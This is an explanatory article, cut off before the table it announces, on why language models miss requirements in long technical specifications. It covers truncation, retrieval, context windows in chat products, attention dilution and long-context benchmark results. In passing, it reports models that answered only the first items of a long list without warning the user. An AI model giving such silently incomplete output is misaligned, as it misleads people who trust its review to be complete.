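# What language models miss when they analyse long technical specifications

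## What happens to a long specification when it is given to a language model?

A technical specification sets out what a product, system or interface must do, in enough detail that one team can build it and another can check the result. Engineers write specifications for aircraft parts, medical devices, network protocols and payment systems, and the large ones run to hundreds or thousands of pages. Much of the work on them is reading to list every requirement, look for contradictions and work out which tests are missing. Engineers now give some of this reading to large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which generate text in reply to text. How much of the document the answer covers depends first on how much of the file the software passed to the model, which the user often cannot see.

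A model processes text as tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent rate of 1.33 tokens a word and notes that real counts vary with the text. The context is everything the model has available at one call: the operator's instructions, the question, the earlier conversation and whatever document text the software has added. The context window is the most tokens a model can take in at one call. Belcak and colleagues point out that this limit can come from the model itself or from the operator's settings. An operator can set it lower than the model allows, and in chat products it is often much lower.

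### Why specifications suffer from partial reading

Skipping part of a specification makes the rest harder to follow than skipping a chapter of a textbook does, because specification writers try to state each thing only once. They divide the text into modules, each a self-contained part that covers one component, interface or procedure. Each module contains requirements, which are single statements that something must, should or may be so, usually numbered so that tests and contracts can cite them. The verb shows how binding a requirement is, so a paraphrase that turns "must" into "should" changes what the product has to do. Limits and tolerances are in tables, where a value is meaningless without its column heading. Each term is defined once, near the front, and then used in every module. Modules also refer to one another, and a requirement may point to a table elsewhere without repeating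 the value in it.

A hypothetical specification with 40 modules, each containing 6,000 tokens and 30 requirements, has 240,000 tokens (about 180,000 words) and 1,200 requirements. That is about the length of *Great Expectations*, which Belcak and colleagues put at roughly 245,000 tokens. In this example, requirement 12 of Module 31 obliges the pump controller to enter the safe state within the time given in a table in Module 9, and Module 2 defines "safe state". A reader needs all three modules to judge whether a test could check this requirement, or whether the requirement contradicts another, and Modules 2 and 31 are some 170,000 tokens apart.

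### Four routes from the file to the model

Full-text analysis means placing the whole document in the context. All of the text is then present, but images may not be. According to OpenAI's help page *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, ChatGPT Enterprise does not process images embedded in files other than PDFs, so a timing diagram in a Word file would never reach the model. According to OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT*, images in a PDF may also be lost if the user saves it as a project file instead of attaching it to the chat. The context window must also have room for instructions and, in most systems, for the answer, so a 240,000-token document needs a window comfortably larger than 240,000 tokens.

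If a document is too long, the software may cut it at a limit, so that the model receives only the part on one side of the cut. This is called truncation. *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, by Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, describes a case from January 2025. Willison sent 63,014 tokens of Python code to a model advertised with a million-token window and asked for a detailed description. He was running the model on his own computer using Ollama, a program that hosts such models. The answer seemed to describe only the last file. A usage report showed that the model had received 2,048 tokens, about 3 per cent of the code, because that was Ollama's default limit. When he raised the limit to 80,000, his computer ran out of memory.

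Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model only the parts of a document that match a query. The software splits the document into chunks, which are passages short enough to index separately, and searches for those that match the query by shared words, similar meaning or both. A search for the pump controller's time limit could find the requirement in Module 31 but miss the definition of "safe state" in Module 2, because that module may never mention pumps.

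An agent is a model that works in steps and uses tools, for example to search and open files. Belcak and colleagues observe that any task with a long input can be handled this way by storing the document as a resource and giving the model a tool for reading parts of it. An agent may also hand some modules to subagents, which are separate model calls with their own contexts, and receive only their reports. Any part that neither the agent nor its subagents open, whether a whole module or the lower half of a long file, never reaches a model. Unlike the gap left by truncation, whose position is set by a fixed number, this gap depends on choices the model makes as it works, so it can fall somewhere else the next time.

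A person or program may shorten the document before the model receives it, either by selecting passages or by summarising. The model then analyses the shorter text and cannot recover what was removed.

### Context windows in late 2026

According to Willison's notes, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro accepted 30,720 tokens of input in early 2024, which is five modules of the example. The leading models now commonly accept a million. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists the windows of the Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the limits for developers who call that model through the company's programming interface (API). Belcak and colleagues give the figures for several other models, including the open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run.

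| Model | Context window (tokens) | The 240,000-token example | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000, with at most 922,000 of input | fits | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,050,000 | fits | Belcak and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 1,000,000 | fits | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,000,000 | fits | Belcak and colleagues |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 1,000,000 | fits | Belcak and colleagues |
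| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 256,000 | fits, with 16,000 tokens to spare | Belcak and colleagues |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open-weight) | 200,000 | overflows by 40,000 | Belcak and colleagues |

A 200,000-token window would hold 33 modules and the start of the 34th, with no space left for a question. About 200 requirements would not fit. The same document takes up less than a quarter of the space in a million-token window.

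Long contexts cost money, however. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so one pass over the example costs $2.40. If a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, the company doubles the input rate for the whole request. Belcak and colleagues measured the operator's cost of serving three open-weight models and found that each generated token was 3.6 to 7 times as expensive with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. This expense is a plausible reason for chat apps to offer a smaller context window than the underlying model supports.

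### What chat products do with a file that is too long

The gap can be wide in ChatGPT. In mid-2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* listed windows for the quick "Instant" version from 16,000 tokens on the free plan to 128,000 on the Pro and Enterprise plans. The slower "Thinking" version had 256,000 tokens on paid plans generally and 400,000 on Pro. The example is shorter than 256,000 tokens but would not fit in that window, because OpenAI reserved half of it for output. The remaining 128,000 tokens could hold only 21 modules. Only the Pro plan, with 272,000 tokens of input, had room for all 40.

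More recent figures come from AI Toolbox's guide *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026). The company sells a browser extension with a context meter, so it has an interest in making the limits look troublesome. The guide reports that OpenAI's plan table in September gave Plus subscribers 54,000 tokens with instant models and 256,000 with reasoning models, while the API offered 1,050,000 for some of the same models. Its free-plan figure agrees with OpenAI's *Pricing*, which gives a total window of 27,000 tokens and an input maximum of about 12 pages.

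Twelve pages is surprisingly little for 27,000 tokens. OpenAI attributes this to system instructions, stored memories about the user and the model's own reasoning, which all share the window. AI Toolbox also reports OpenAI's estimates of 320 pages for the 256,000-token window and 680 for the 400,000-token one. Those match the earlier input limits of 128,000 and 272,000 tokens at exactly 400 tokens a page. At that rate, 12 pages would be only 4,800 tokens, less than a single module. Users may not find these numbers where they used to be, because OpenAI's newer help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, lists models and thinking levels for each plan but not context windows.

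A successful upload to OpenAI shows only that the file reached the company's servers, not how much of it went into the model's context. The company accepts text files of up to 2 million tokens, which is about twice GPT-6 Astra's context window and more than eight times the length of the example.

According to OpenAI's Enterprise help page, when a single document exceeds 110,000 tokens, ChatGPT Enterprise puts the first 110,000 into the context and sends the rest only to a private search index. In the example, the context holds 18 complete modules and a third of Module 19. The model can reach the rest of Module 19 and the other 21 modules, including the pump requirement in Module 31, only through search. The product therefore combines truncation with retrieval, and the order of the modules in the file determines which ones go into the context.

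Splitting the file changes which parts of the specification reach the model. When several documents together exceed the limit, ChatGPT Enterprise first divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to what is left of each. With 40 files of 6,000 tokens, one per module, each file would get 1,375 tokens in each round. The context would then hold 2,750 tokens of every module, a little under half. With a single file, the same 110,000 tokens would hold 18 modules in full and nothing from most of the others. The single file would work better for a question about one early module, while the split might work better for a rough survey of all 40, provided the included parts are the ones that matter.

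Search makes up for some of the loss. According to the same page, GPT-series models ran one search per prompt, while the o-series, OpenAI's earlier line of reasoning models, typically ran two or three and could do poorly when a question needed more. So few searches suit "what is the time limit for the pump controller?" far better than "list every requirement". OpenAI warns that the approach can work poorly for summarising very large documents or comparing several, and advises users who need every state's HR policies to ask about one state at a time. The page covers models with a 128,000-token window and says details may change without notice, so the 110,000 figure has probably changed.

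When Gemini 3.1 was current, Google's help pages listed the Gemini app's context window as 32,000 tokens without a subscription, 128,000 on the AI Plus plan and 1 million on AI Pro and Ultra. Google's *Upload & analyze files in Gemini Apps* says that users may see the warning "Your uploads may be too large for the best results". It explains that Gemini may then miss connections or details, especially when the prompt depends on many details scattered through large files, as a specification review does. The same page lists a window of 192,000 tokens for Deep Think, Gemini's mode for harder problems. An engineer on a million-token plan who switches to Deep Think for a difficult question about the example moves from a window that holds all 40 modules to one that holds at most 32.

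Some subscribers doubt that Gemini's million-token window lasts through a conversation. Simons (2026) collected their complaints in June for the technology site Android Authority, in *Users say Gemini starts forgetting long before it's supposed to*. One user claimed that Gemini could take in a massive file with the first prompt, but that its memory of the conversation then shrank to around 16,000 tokens, losing earlier instructions and code. Others noted that AI Studio, a separate Google platform, offered the full window. Google had not answered Simons's questions when the article appeared, and the 16,000 figure comes from a single user. If the pattern is real, though, Gemini could draw on the whole specification for its first answer but only a small part of it by the tenth, even with the file still attached to the chat.

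Anthropic's limits vary by product as well as by model. Claude Opus 4.6 has a window of 500,000 tokens in ordinary chat, a million in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and 200,000 in Claude Cowork, so the example would fit in the first two but not in Cowork. Claude Sonnet 5 has a million-token window in Cowork, but the app automatically compacts the conversation at 500,000. In chats on paid plans with code execution switched on, Claude summarises earlier messages as the conversation approaches the limit. Anthropic says the full history remains available for reference, but a very large first message can still run into the limit. Documents can also be stored in a project, a workspace with its own files. Anthropic says that projects on paid plans scale automatically to large amounts of content through RAG, which loads only the relevant parts. The model then doesn't receive the whole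 uploaded specification at once, whereas in a chat it might.

### Three ways to lose a requirement

Suppose the analysis leaves out the pump requirement. This is an omission, meaning that relevant content from the source is missing from the output. The output alone does not show how it happened. The text may never have reached the model because it came after the point where the document was cut off, matched no search, or was in a file that no agent opened. It may have been in the context without affecting the model's work. Or the model may have used the requirement, for instance to work out that two modules conflict, and then left it out of the written answer.

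Coverage is the share of a document's modules or lines that entered a model's context at some point, and recall is the share of the relevant items in the document that the output reports. If ChatGPT Enterprise placed the first 110,000 tokens of the example in context and no search added anything, coverage would be 46 per cent, and the model could report at most about 550 of the 1,200 requirements. If it reported 495 of them, all correctly, recall would be 41 per cent. Precision, the share of the items in the output that are correct, would be 100 per cent, so a reviewer who checked every listed requirement against the source would find no mistake. To find the omissions, the reviewer would have to start from the specification and look for requirements missing from the output.

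A larger context window helps only if the model never received the text, so it is useful to check whether it did. Asking the model about the missing requirement can mislead in a product with a search index, because the question itself triggers a search. A correct answer then shows that the index contains the passage, but not whether the model had it during the original analysis. Willison had better evidence, a count of the tokens that went into the model.

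Output length is also limited. GPT-6 Astra can generate at most 128,000 tokens in one response, including any reasoning it writes out first. That leaves at most about 107 tokens for each of the 1,200 requirements, but the example specification has 200 tokens of text per requirement. Even a model that had used every word of the specification could not return all of it in one response. If asked to set out all the requirements with their tables and definitions, it has to shorten or drop some.

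## If the whole document fits, why can a model still overlook a passage?

A model that receives all 40 modules in the example may still leave out the pump requirement. For every token it writes, the model repeats a calculation called attention, which helps determine how much each passage in the context contributes to the answer.

### How attention works

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them. Attention is the step that carries information from one token's vector to another's. Suppose the context holds the specification followed by the question "How quickly must the pump controller enter the safe state?", and the model is about to write the first token of its answer. Each layer then does the following:

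1. It computes a query from the vector at the last position. The query is another vector, and it encodes roughly what sort of information would be useful there.
2. It computes a key and a value for every token in the context. The key is for matching against queries, and the value holds what the token can pass on.
3. It multiplies the query and each key number by number and adds up the products. The sum, scaled by a constant, is that token's score. A good match gives a high score.
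4. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using a formula called softmax.
5. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and uses the total to update the vector at the last position.

After the last layer, the model chooses a token, adds it to the context and starts again. For n tokens with scores s₁ to sₙ, softmax gives token i the following weight, where exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x:

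weightᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The exponential strongly favours high scores, since one extra point makes a token's exponential 2.7 times as large. But even a token that matches poorly adds to the sum, so each additional token slightly reduces the weight of the others.

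### How length dilutes the weights

Suppose a single token in the specification holds the answer, and its score exceeds every other token's by 10. Its weight is then e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1), where n is the number of tokens in the context and e¹⁰ is about 22,026. If the context holds one module of 6,000 tokens, the relevant token gets 79 per cent of the weight. At 10,000 tokens it gets 69 per cent, at 240,000 tokens 8 per cent and at a million tokens 2 per cent. The relevant token matches the question equally well in all four cases, but in the longer contexts the irrelevant tokens are so numerous that their tiny shares add up to most of the total, an effect researchers call attention dilution.

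In a real model, each layer runs many attention calculations side by side, called heads, and each head scores the tokens in its own way. One head that finds the pump requirement may be enough, and a later layer can pick up what an earlier one missed. Training can also increase the right token's lead over the others. A lead of 13.2 instead of 10 would bring the weight at 240,000 tokens back to 69 per cent, so the lead has to grow only slowly as the document gets longer. But the example understates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that all the other tokens match equally badly. A specification with 1,200 requirements probably has dozens about controllers and time limits, and their tokens would score nearly as high as the right one.

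### Dilution measured inside a model

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight the right passage receives as the context grows. They built BlockSearch, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), from the open-weight model Qwen3. Given a collection of short documents and a question, BlockSearch outputs the four-digit code of the document that answers the question. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on 500 to 10,000, or roughly 47,000 to 950,000 tokens. On MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions and passages, the model's first choice was the right document for 95.8 per cent of questions with 500 documents and 0.2 per cent with 10,000 (a measure called Recall@1).

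The researchers then examined layer 19 of the model's 28, where it selects the first digit of its answer. They measured the size of the attention output that came from the right document relative to the size of the whole output. This ratio was 0.91 with 500 documents, 0.19 with 2,500 and 0.01 with 10,000. The whole output shrank by only about a third, so the layer still passed on a strong signal, but it now came almost entirely from the wrong documents.

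The softmax arithmetic explains only part of this. In the six heads that contributed most to finding the right document, its weight fell from 82 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and its odds against all the other documents combined fell by a factor of about 2,800. Having 20 times as many documents accounts for a factor of 20, as in the worked example. The remaining factor of 140 came from a drop in the right document's score relative to the others. BlockSearch processes each document separately, so a document's keys hardly change when more documents are added. The query must therefore have changed, presumably because dilution in the earlier layers had already blurred it.

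Some attention heads ranked the right document first even when the model's answer was wrong. With 5,000 documents, at least one head in layer 19 ranked the right one first for 33 per cent of the questions, but the model answered only 19 per cent correctly. With 10,000 documents, the heads mostly failed too, and at least one ranked the right document first for only 8 per cent of the questions.

To test this diagnosis, the researchers changed how BlockSearch computes attention. One change multiplies all attention scores by a number that grows with the logarithm of the number of documents. In the worked example, a similar rule that left the lead at 10 for 10,000 tokens would raise it to about 13.5 for 240,000, and the relevant token would keep 74 per cent of the weight instead of 8. In BlockSearch, the change raised Recall@1 with 10,000 documents from 0.2 to about 17 per cent. Another change,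 applied from the middle layers onward, keeps only the 256 best-matching documents and raised Recall@1 to 18.8 per cent. Both together gave about 20 per cent. Adding a constant to the sum in the denominator gave only 2.5 per cent, because a constant does not grow with the number of documents.

Twenty per cent is still a poor score, but a conventional search method did no better. The researchers trained a dense retriever, which turns each document and each question into a single vector and picks the document whose vector is closest to the question's. Its score fell from 95.5 to 20.2 per cent, even though it does not compare documents through attention and so cannot be affected by dilution across the collection. The larger collections were harder to search by any method because the researchers had filled them with passages that closely resembled the right answers, up to 24 for each question.

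The score of Gemini-3-flash, a commercial model with no special training for the task, fell from 95.0 per cent with 500 documents to 16.2 per cent with 10,000. Most of that fall probably reflects the look-alike passages rather than an inability to use most of its million-token window, since the model lost 79 points and the dense retriever lost 75. On HotpotQA, another set of questions, the dense retriever still scored 79.5 per cent with 10,000 documents, and the version of BlockSearch that kept only 256 of them scored 78.5. Gollapudi and colleagues found the same dilution in a second small open model, but they did not measure attention inside Gemini, so dilution is only a plausible explanation for its errors. The MS MARCO test is perhaps more relevant to specifications than HotpotQA, since many requirements are near-copies of one another.

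### Losses that dilution cannot explain

A model can also find the right passage and still get the answer wrong. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two failures by making the passage as easy to find as possible. They split short problems that models usually solve into evidence and a question. In the simplest task, the evidence is a list of 50 variables with their values, and the question asks for the sum of three. The other problems came from the standard tests GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and HumanEval (programming). They put the evidence first and the question last, with up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation from the original as a failure.

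Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly when essays lengthened its context to 30,000 tokens, about as many as without them. But its accuracy in answering the same problems fell by 24.2 percentage points. Across tasks, much of the loss appeared within the first 7,000 tokens, or little more than one module of the example.

The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces, but accuracy still fell. With 30,000 spaces, Llama lost 48 points on the variable sums, and Mistral-7B, another small open-weight model, lost 30 points on GSM8K. In one failure, the problem defined x1 as 100, x2 as x1 and x3 as x2 + 46, and asked for x3. With 25,000 spaces inserted, the model wrote that x2 equals 100 and, a few lines later, that it did not have the value of x2.

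Next they moved the spaces to the front, putting the evidence directly before the question. The losses were smaller but still reached 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. In the last variation, the filler stayed between the evidence and the question, but a mask excluded it from attention. Masked tokens get no weight and don't reduce the weight on other tokens, so the model could use only the text in the short version. The only difference was that the evidence and the question were 30,000 positions apart.

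| Task | Llama, no filler | Llama, 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral, no filler | Mistral, 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable sums | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| MMLU | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| HumanEval | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

Dilution cannot have caused these losses, because the masked tokens had no weight. Distance can't explain the losses that occurred when the spaces came before the evidence, because the evidence and the question were then side by side. At least two things therefore seem to go wrong in long contexts. Du and colleagues connect the effect of distance with a bias that models acquire in training. Training data presumably contains far more examples of related words close together than tens of thousands of tokens apart. A model might therefore quote both the pump requirement and the distant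 definition of "safe state" correctly and still misjudge whether a proposed test covers the requirement.

The larger commercial models of the time held up better. With up to 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on the variable sums and at most 8.5 points on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 improved on GSM8K. Claude had the largest loss, 67.6 points on MMLU, but its figures need some caution. The text refers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet while the results table lists Claude 3.5, and the table has identical numbers for variable sums and programming, which looks like a copying error. The researchers also didn't test whether the commercial models could recite the evidence, because these models sometimes refused to. The finding that scores fall despite perfect retrieval therefore rests on two small models that are now old.

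Du and colleagues also propose a remedy in which the model first recites the relevant evidence from the long context, then solves the problem from a short, fresh prompt containing only the recited text and the problem. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 35.5 to 66.7 per cent. Accuracy also rose without filler, from 70.6 to 76.2 per cent, so shortening the context can't be the whole reason for the gain. The gains for GPT-4o were small. On the harder of two question-answering tasks from RULER, a standard long-context test, its score rose from 68.4 to 72.4 per cent at 32,000 tokens and from 63.2 to 65.4 at 128,000. On the easier task it gained nothing at 128,000. The method also depends on a complete recitation, because the second prompt lacks anything the model failed to recite.

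### Does the position of a passage matter?

Du and colleagues put the evidence at the beginning because *Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Nelson Liu and colleagues, had shown that models used information less reliably near the middle of the context than at the beginning or the end. Such a model would have been least reliable on the modules around number 20, and moving a module within the file could have changed the answer.

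Later models have largely lost this weakness in simple lookups. The best evidence is Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a study of 18 models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must find one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack). They tried 11 positions for the needle and found no notable differences in performance. This result goes against Chroma's commercial interest, since the company sells retrieval software and would benefit from showing that long contexts work badly.

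Position still mattered when the models had to copy. In another of Chroma's tests, the input was a single word repeated up to 10,000 times with one different word among them, such as "apples" among "apple". The models had to reproduce the whole input exactly. They placed the odd word most accurately when it came near the beginning, especially in long inputs. The output grew with the input, as it does when an engineer asks for all the requirements in a module word for word.

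### Wording and look-alike passages

The needle test is easy when the question and the needle share words. Chroma wrote eight needles for each question, some close to its wording and others more ambiguous. On short inputs, the better models did well with all of them. As the researchers added filler, performance fell faster for the needles that resembled the question less. The needles and questions stayed the same, so the added length must have caused the decline. The harder case arises when an engineer asks which requirements prevent overheating and the relevant one reads only, "The controller must open relay K3 at 85 °C."

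Chroma also added distractors, which are sentences on the same subject that do not answer the question. The question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, and the needle was advice to write every week. One distractor gave a professor's advice instead, and another gave advice from a high school classmate. A single distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to respond that they could find no answer, which is easier for a reviewer to notice than the confident wrong answers that GPT models gave more often. Specifications are full of distractors, such as the same kind of time limit for a different pump or operating mode.

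To Chroma's surprise, all 18 models performed better when the haystack's sentences were shuffled than when they were in their original order. Chroma offers no firm explanation. The result doesn't justify shuffling a specification, because each needle made sense alone, while a requirement often depends on its heading and the text around it. But it does suggest that tests with random filler underestimate how hard it is to find a sentence in a coherent document. Chroma also compared needles that blended in with the haystack with needles that stood out, but the results were inconclusive. Blending in made the needle harder to find among essays but made little difference among research papers.

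Chroma's most realistic test used 306 questions about long chat histories. Models were given either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or a focused version with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the focused version. Letting them reason at length before answering helped with both versions but did not close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not contain the dates it needed, although it did. Chroma sells retrieval, so the result suits its business, but someone had already picked out the relevant text for the focused version, and no retrieval system can be sure of doing that. Chroma also published its code, and Du and colleagues, who work at universities, Amazon and a national laboratory, used a different method and also found that models did worse with longer inputs.

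### What the newest models have changed

All these tests used models that are now old, and scores on some long-context tests have since risen sharply. The test that developers now cite most prominently is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), which Mai and Attia describe in *HELM Long Context*. The model receives a long artificial conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as "write a poem about tapirs", and gets a different poem each time. The model must then reproduce one of the poems, for instance the second, preceded by a given code. The score measures how closely the reply matches the original text, and a reply without the code scores zero. The other poems about tapirs are distractors, so the test resembles Chroma's harder conditions more than a plain needle test.

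The table uses the version with eight hidden matching requests. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March, collected the scores of the models that were new at the time. OpenAI published the other scores in September with GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
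| GPT-5.4 | not given | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% | OpenAI |

The scores in the last column are not perfectly comparable, because those for the three OpenAI models cover inputs from 512,000 to a million tokens, while those for Gemini and Claude are for a million. Even so, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 36.6 to 96.3 per cent between March and September. Willison suggested that the company may have overcome one of the field's persistent problems. OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, measured in its research environment or through the API, and ChatGPT plans with smaller windows can't accept inputs this long. OpenAI's comparison includes no MRCR scores for the autumn Claude and Gemini models.

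Scores on shorter inputs can hide a decline on longer ones. *Long Context Benchmarks* points out that GPT-5.2 scored 98.2 per cent between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, but its window ended at 256,000. The decline became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million tokens.

GPT-6 Astra's scores show that a model can reliably pick one passage from several similar ones in a very long context, contrary to the older view. If the requested poems were spread through the conversation, the scores also suggest that the model has little or no blind spot in the middle. Such a model should therefore reliably find the pump requirement in a context of 240,000 tokens when asked about it directly, in words close to those of the specification.

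MRCR results reveal less about how a model handles questions worded differently from the text, because an MRCR prompt identifies the text to retrieve by subject and number. The model also doesn't have to reason about the text it finds, which is where the models in Du and colleagues' experiments failed. Gollapudi and colleagues report that MSA-4B, a model designed for contexts of many millions of tokens, was nearly perfect on needle tests, yet its score on MS MARCO fell from 93.8 per cent with 500 documents to 16.0 per cent with 10,000.

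GraphWalks comes closer to tracing cross-references. The model receives a long list of links between coded points and must follow them outward from a starting point. Agentpedia, a website that quotes Anthropic's figures, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on this task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, where 100 means that it found every correct point and no others. The older Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. Mythos 5 did better on a simpler task, which asks only for the points that link directly to a given one, scoring 97.5 at a million tokens. Chroma notes that a longer input in GraphWalks also means a larger network to search, which may account for some of the decline between 256,000 and a million tokens.

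The pump requirement needs two such steps, one to the table in Module 9 and one to the definition in Module 2. Finding every requirement with a missing or contradictory reference is harder, because the engineer's question does not specify which passages to look for.

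## Does a model that can find one passage also examine all of them?

To answer an engineer who asks for the pump controller's time limit, a model needs only one requirement and the table it cites, so the task stays about the same size however long the specification is. Finding the requirements that no test could verify takes more work as requirements are added, because the model must judge each of the 1,200 separately. A search for contradictions grows faster still, because it concerns pairs of requirements. The example contains 719,400 possible pairs, although a reader can dismiss most of them at once because they concern unrelated subjects.

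Most of the work in reviewing a specification is checking every requirement, and small error rates add up. In a specification with 1,200 requirements, a model that judges each one correctly 99 per cent of the time gets about 12 wrong. At 99.9 per cent it gets about one wrong, and if the errors are independent, the chance of a review with no errors is about 30 per cent (0.999 to the power 1,200).

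*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave the same models tasks of both kinds. In one, the model had to follow an eight-step chain through 320 shuffled records of small computations, where each result determined which record it needed next. GPT-5.6 Sol, reading the whole input directly, got the entire chain right in 94 per cent of cases. In another task, the model had to find the 15 memos that contradicted the others in a set of 700 memos containing 2,500 statements. For example, one memo might say that Ms Lee teaches Algebra 101, another that she works on Monday at 9 a.m., and a third that the Algebra 101 teacher works on Friday afternoon. GPT-5.6 Sol named exactly the right 15 in 44 per cent of cases. The other four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K2.6, never did so when reading directly.

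An answer with 14 of the 15 memos counted as a failure, so the model may have found far more than 44 per cent of the contradictions. The two tasks also differ in other ways. But the memo task is close to what a specification reviewer does. The same model solved it every time when it worked as an agent, collecting the facts in a table and checking them with a script.

### Judging one item and listing them all

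The difference appears even in very short texts. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter", then asked them either to judge whether a single word fitted the rule or to list every word that did. They scored both tasks with F1, which combines precision and recall, so listing all 15 words does not earn a high score. Across four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen2.5, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing.

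A model that judges a word is asked about that word directly. When it writes a list, it must choose what to write next and when to stop, and nothing forces it to consider the words it leaves out. These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason, its gap between judging and listing shrank from 0.26 to 0.01. However, reasoning through 15 words takes much less space than reasoning through the 1,200 requirements in a specification.

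### What happens as the number of items grows

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, a paper presented at the computational linguistics conference ACL, tested how many items a model can handle in one prompt. They chose eight tasks that models do well one item at a time:

- adding up the answers to simple sums
- counting odd numbers
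- counting positive film reviews
- counting news articles about technology
- counting paragraphs in English
- counting names of people
- counting uses of the word "women" in tweets
- counting paragraphs in which "apple" means the company.

They first gave the items one by one to a panel of models and kept only those that every model got right, so that no single item was too hard. They then put between 2 and 2,000 of these items in a prompt and asked 16 models for the total. Only the exact total counted as a success.

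The models' performance declined slightly at 20 to 100 items and noticeably above 200. At 1,000 items or more, no model succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, and at 2,000 all were below 20 per cent. Averaged over all sizes, GPT-5 scored 81.8 per cent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 60.3. Shuffling the items made little difference.

The example specification has 1,200 requirements, which is in the range where the models' accuracy collapsed. An exact total is a harsh measure because one wrong item can spoil it. In a second version of the test, the models also had to write down an answer for each item. In runs with at least one wrong item, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 5.5 wrong on average and Grok 4 Fast got 117 wrong. A reviewer could probably tolerate Gemini's error count, but not Grok's. The researchers also capped the output at 20,000 tokens, which allows only 10 tokens per item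 at 2,000 items, so some of the collapse may be due to the output limit.

More items also make a longer prompt, so Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the number of items from the effect of length. They padded every item with irrelevant sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue."), which raised the average item length from 136 to 326 tokens. For a given number of items, the success rate stayed about the same. They also built prompts from the longest and shortest items and calculated Spearman correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. Success had a correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with prompt length. Among prompts with the same number of items, the correlation with length almost disappeared.

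Length still matters in other settings. Du and colleagues found that filler alone reduced performance when they added up to 30,000 tokens to short problems. The padding in this experiment only multiplied the length by 2.4 and was repetitive and easy to recognise, and the researchers did not test extremely long inputs. For a specification, the result suggests that dividing the work by number of requirements may matter more than dividing it by number of pages. A 6,000-token table of 200 one-line requirements could be harder to review in full than a 6,000-token module with 30 requirements.

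In 171 of 4,620 runs of the item-by-item version, the model answered for the first few items and left out the rest, almost always when there were 500 or more items. The models rarely warned the user. They suggested working in batches in only 27 of those runs, and 19 of the 27 came from GPT-5 Nano.

### Questions that depend on the whole text

*OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which most of the text matters to the answer. Its first part, Oolong-synth, combines short texts from standard collections, such as text messages, app reviews and news headlines, each with a date and a user number. The model might have to report how many messages are spam, which category is most common for certain users, or whether positive reviews became more frequent after a given date. The messages are not labelled as spam or not spam, so a keyword search cannot answer the question.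 The model has to classify each message, keep track of the results and combine them.

The researchers removed the few texts that two weaker models both misclassified. They also gave partial credit for numerical answers. An answer that is off by n scores 0.75 to the power n, so an error of one scores 75 per cent and an error of ten scores about 6 per cent. The table gives average scores by length of input.

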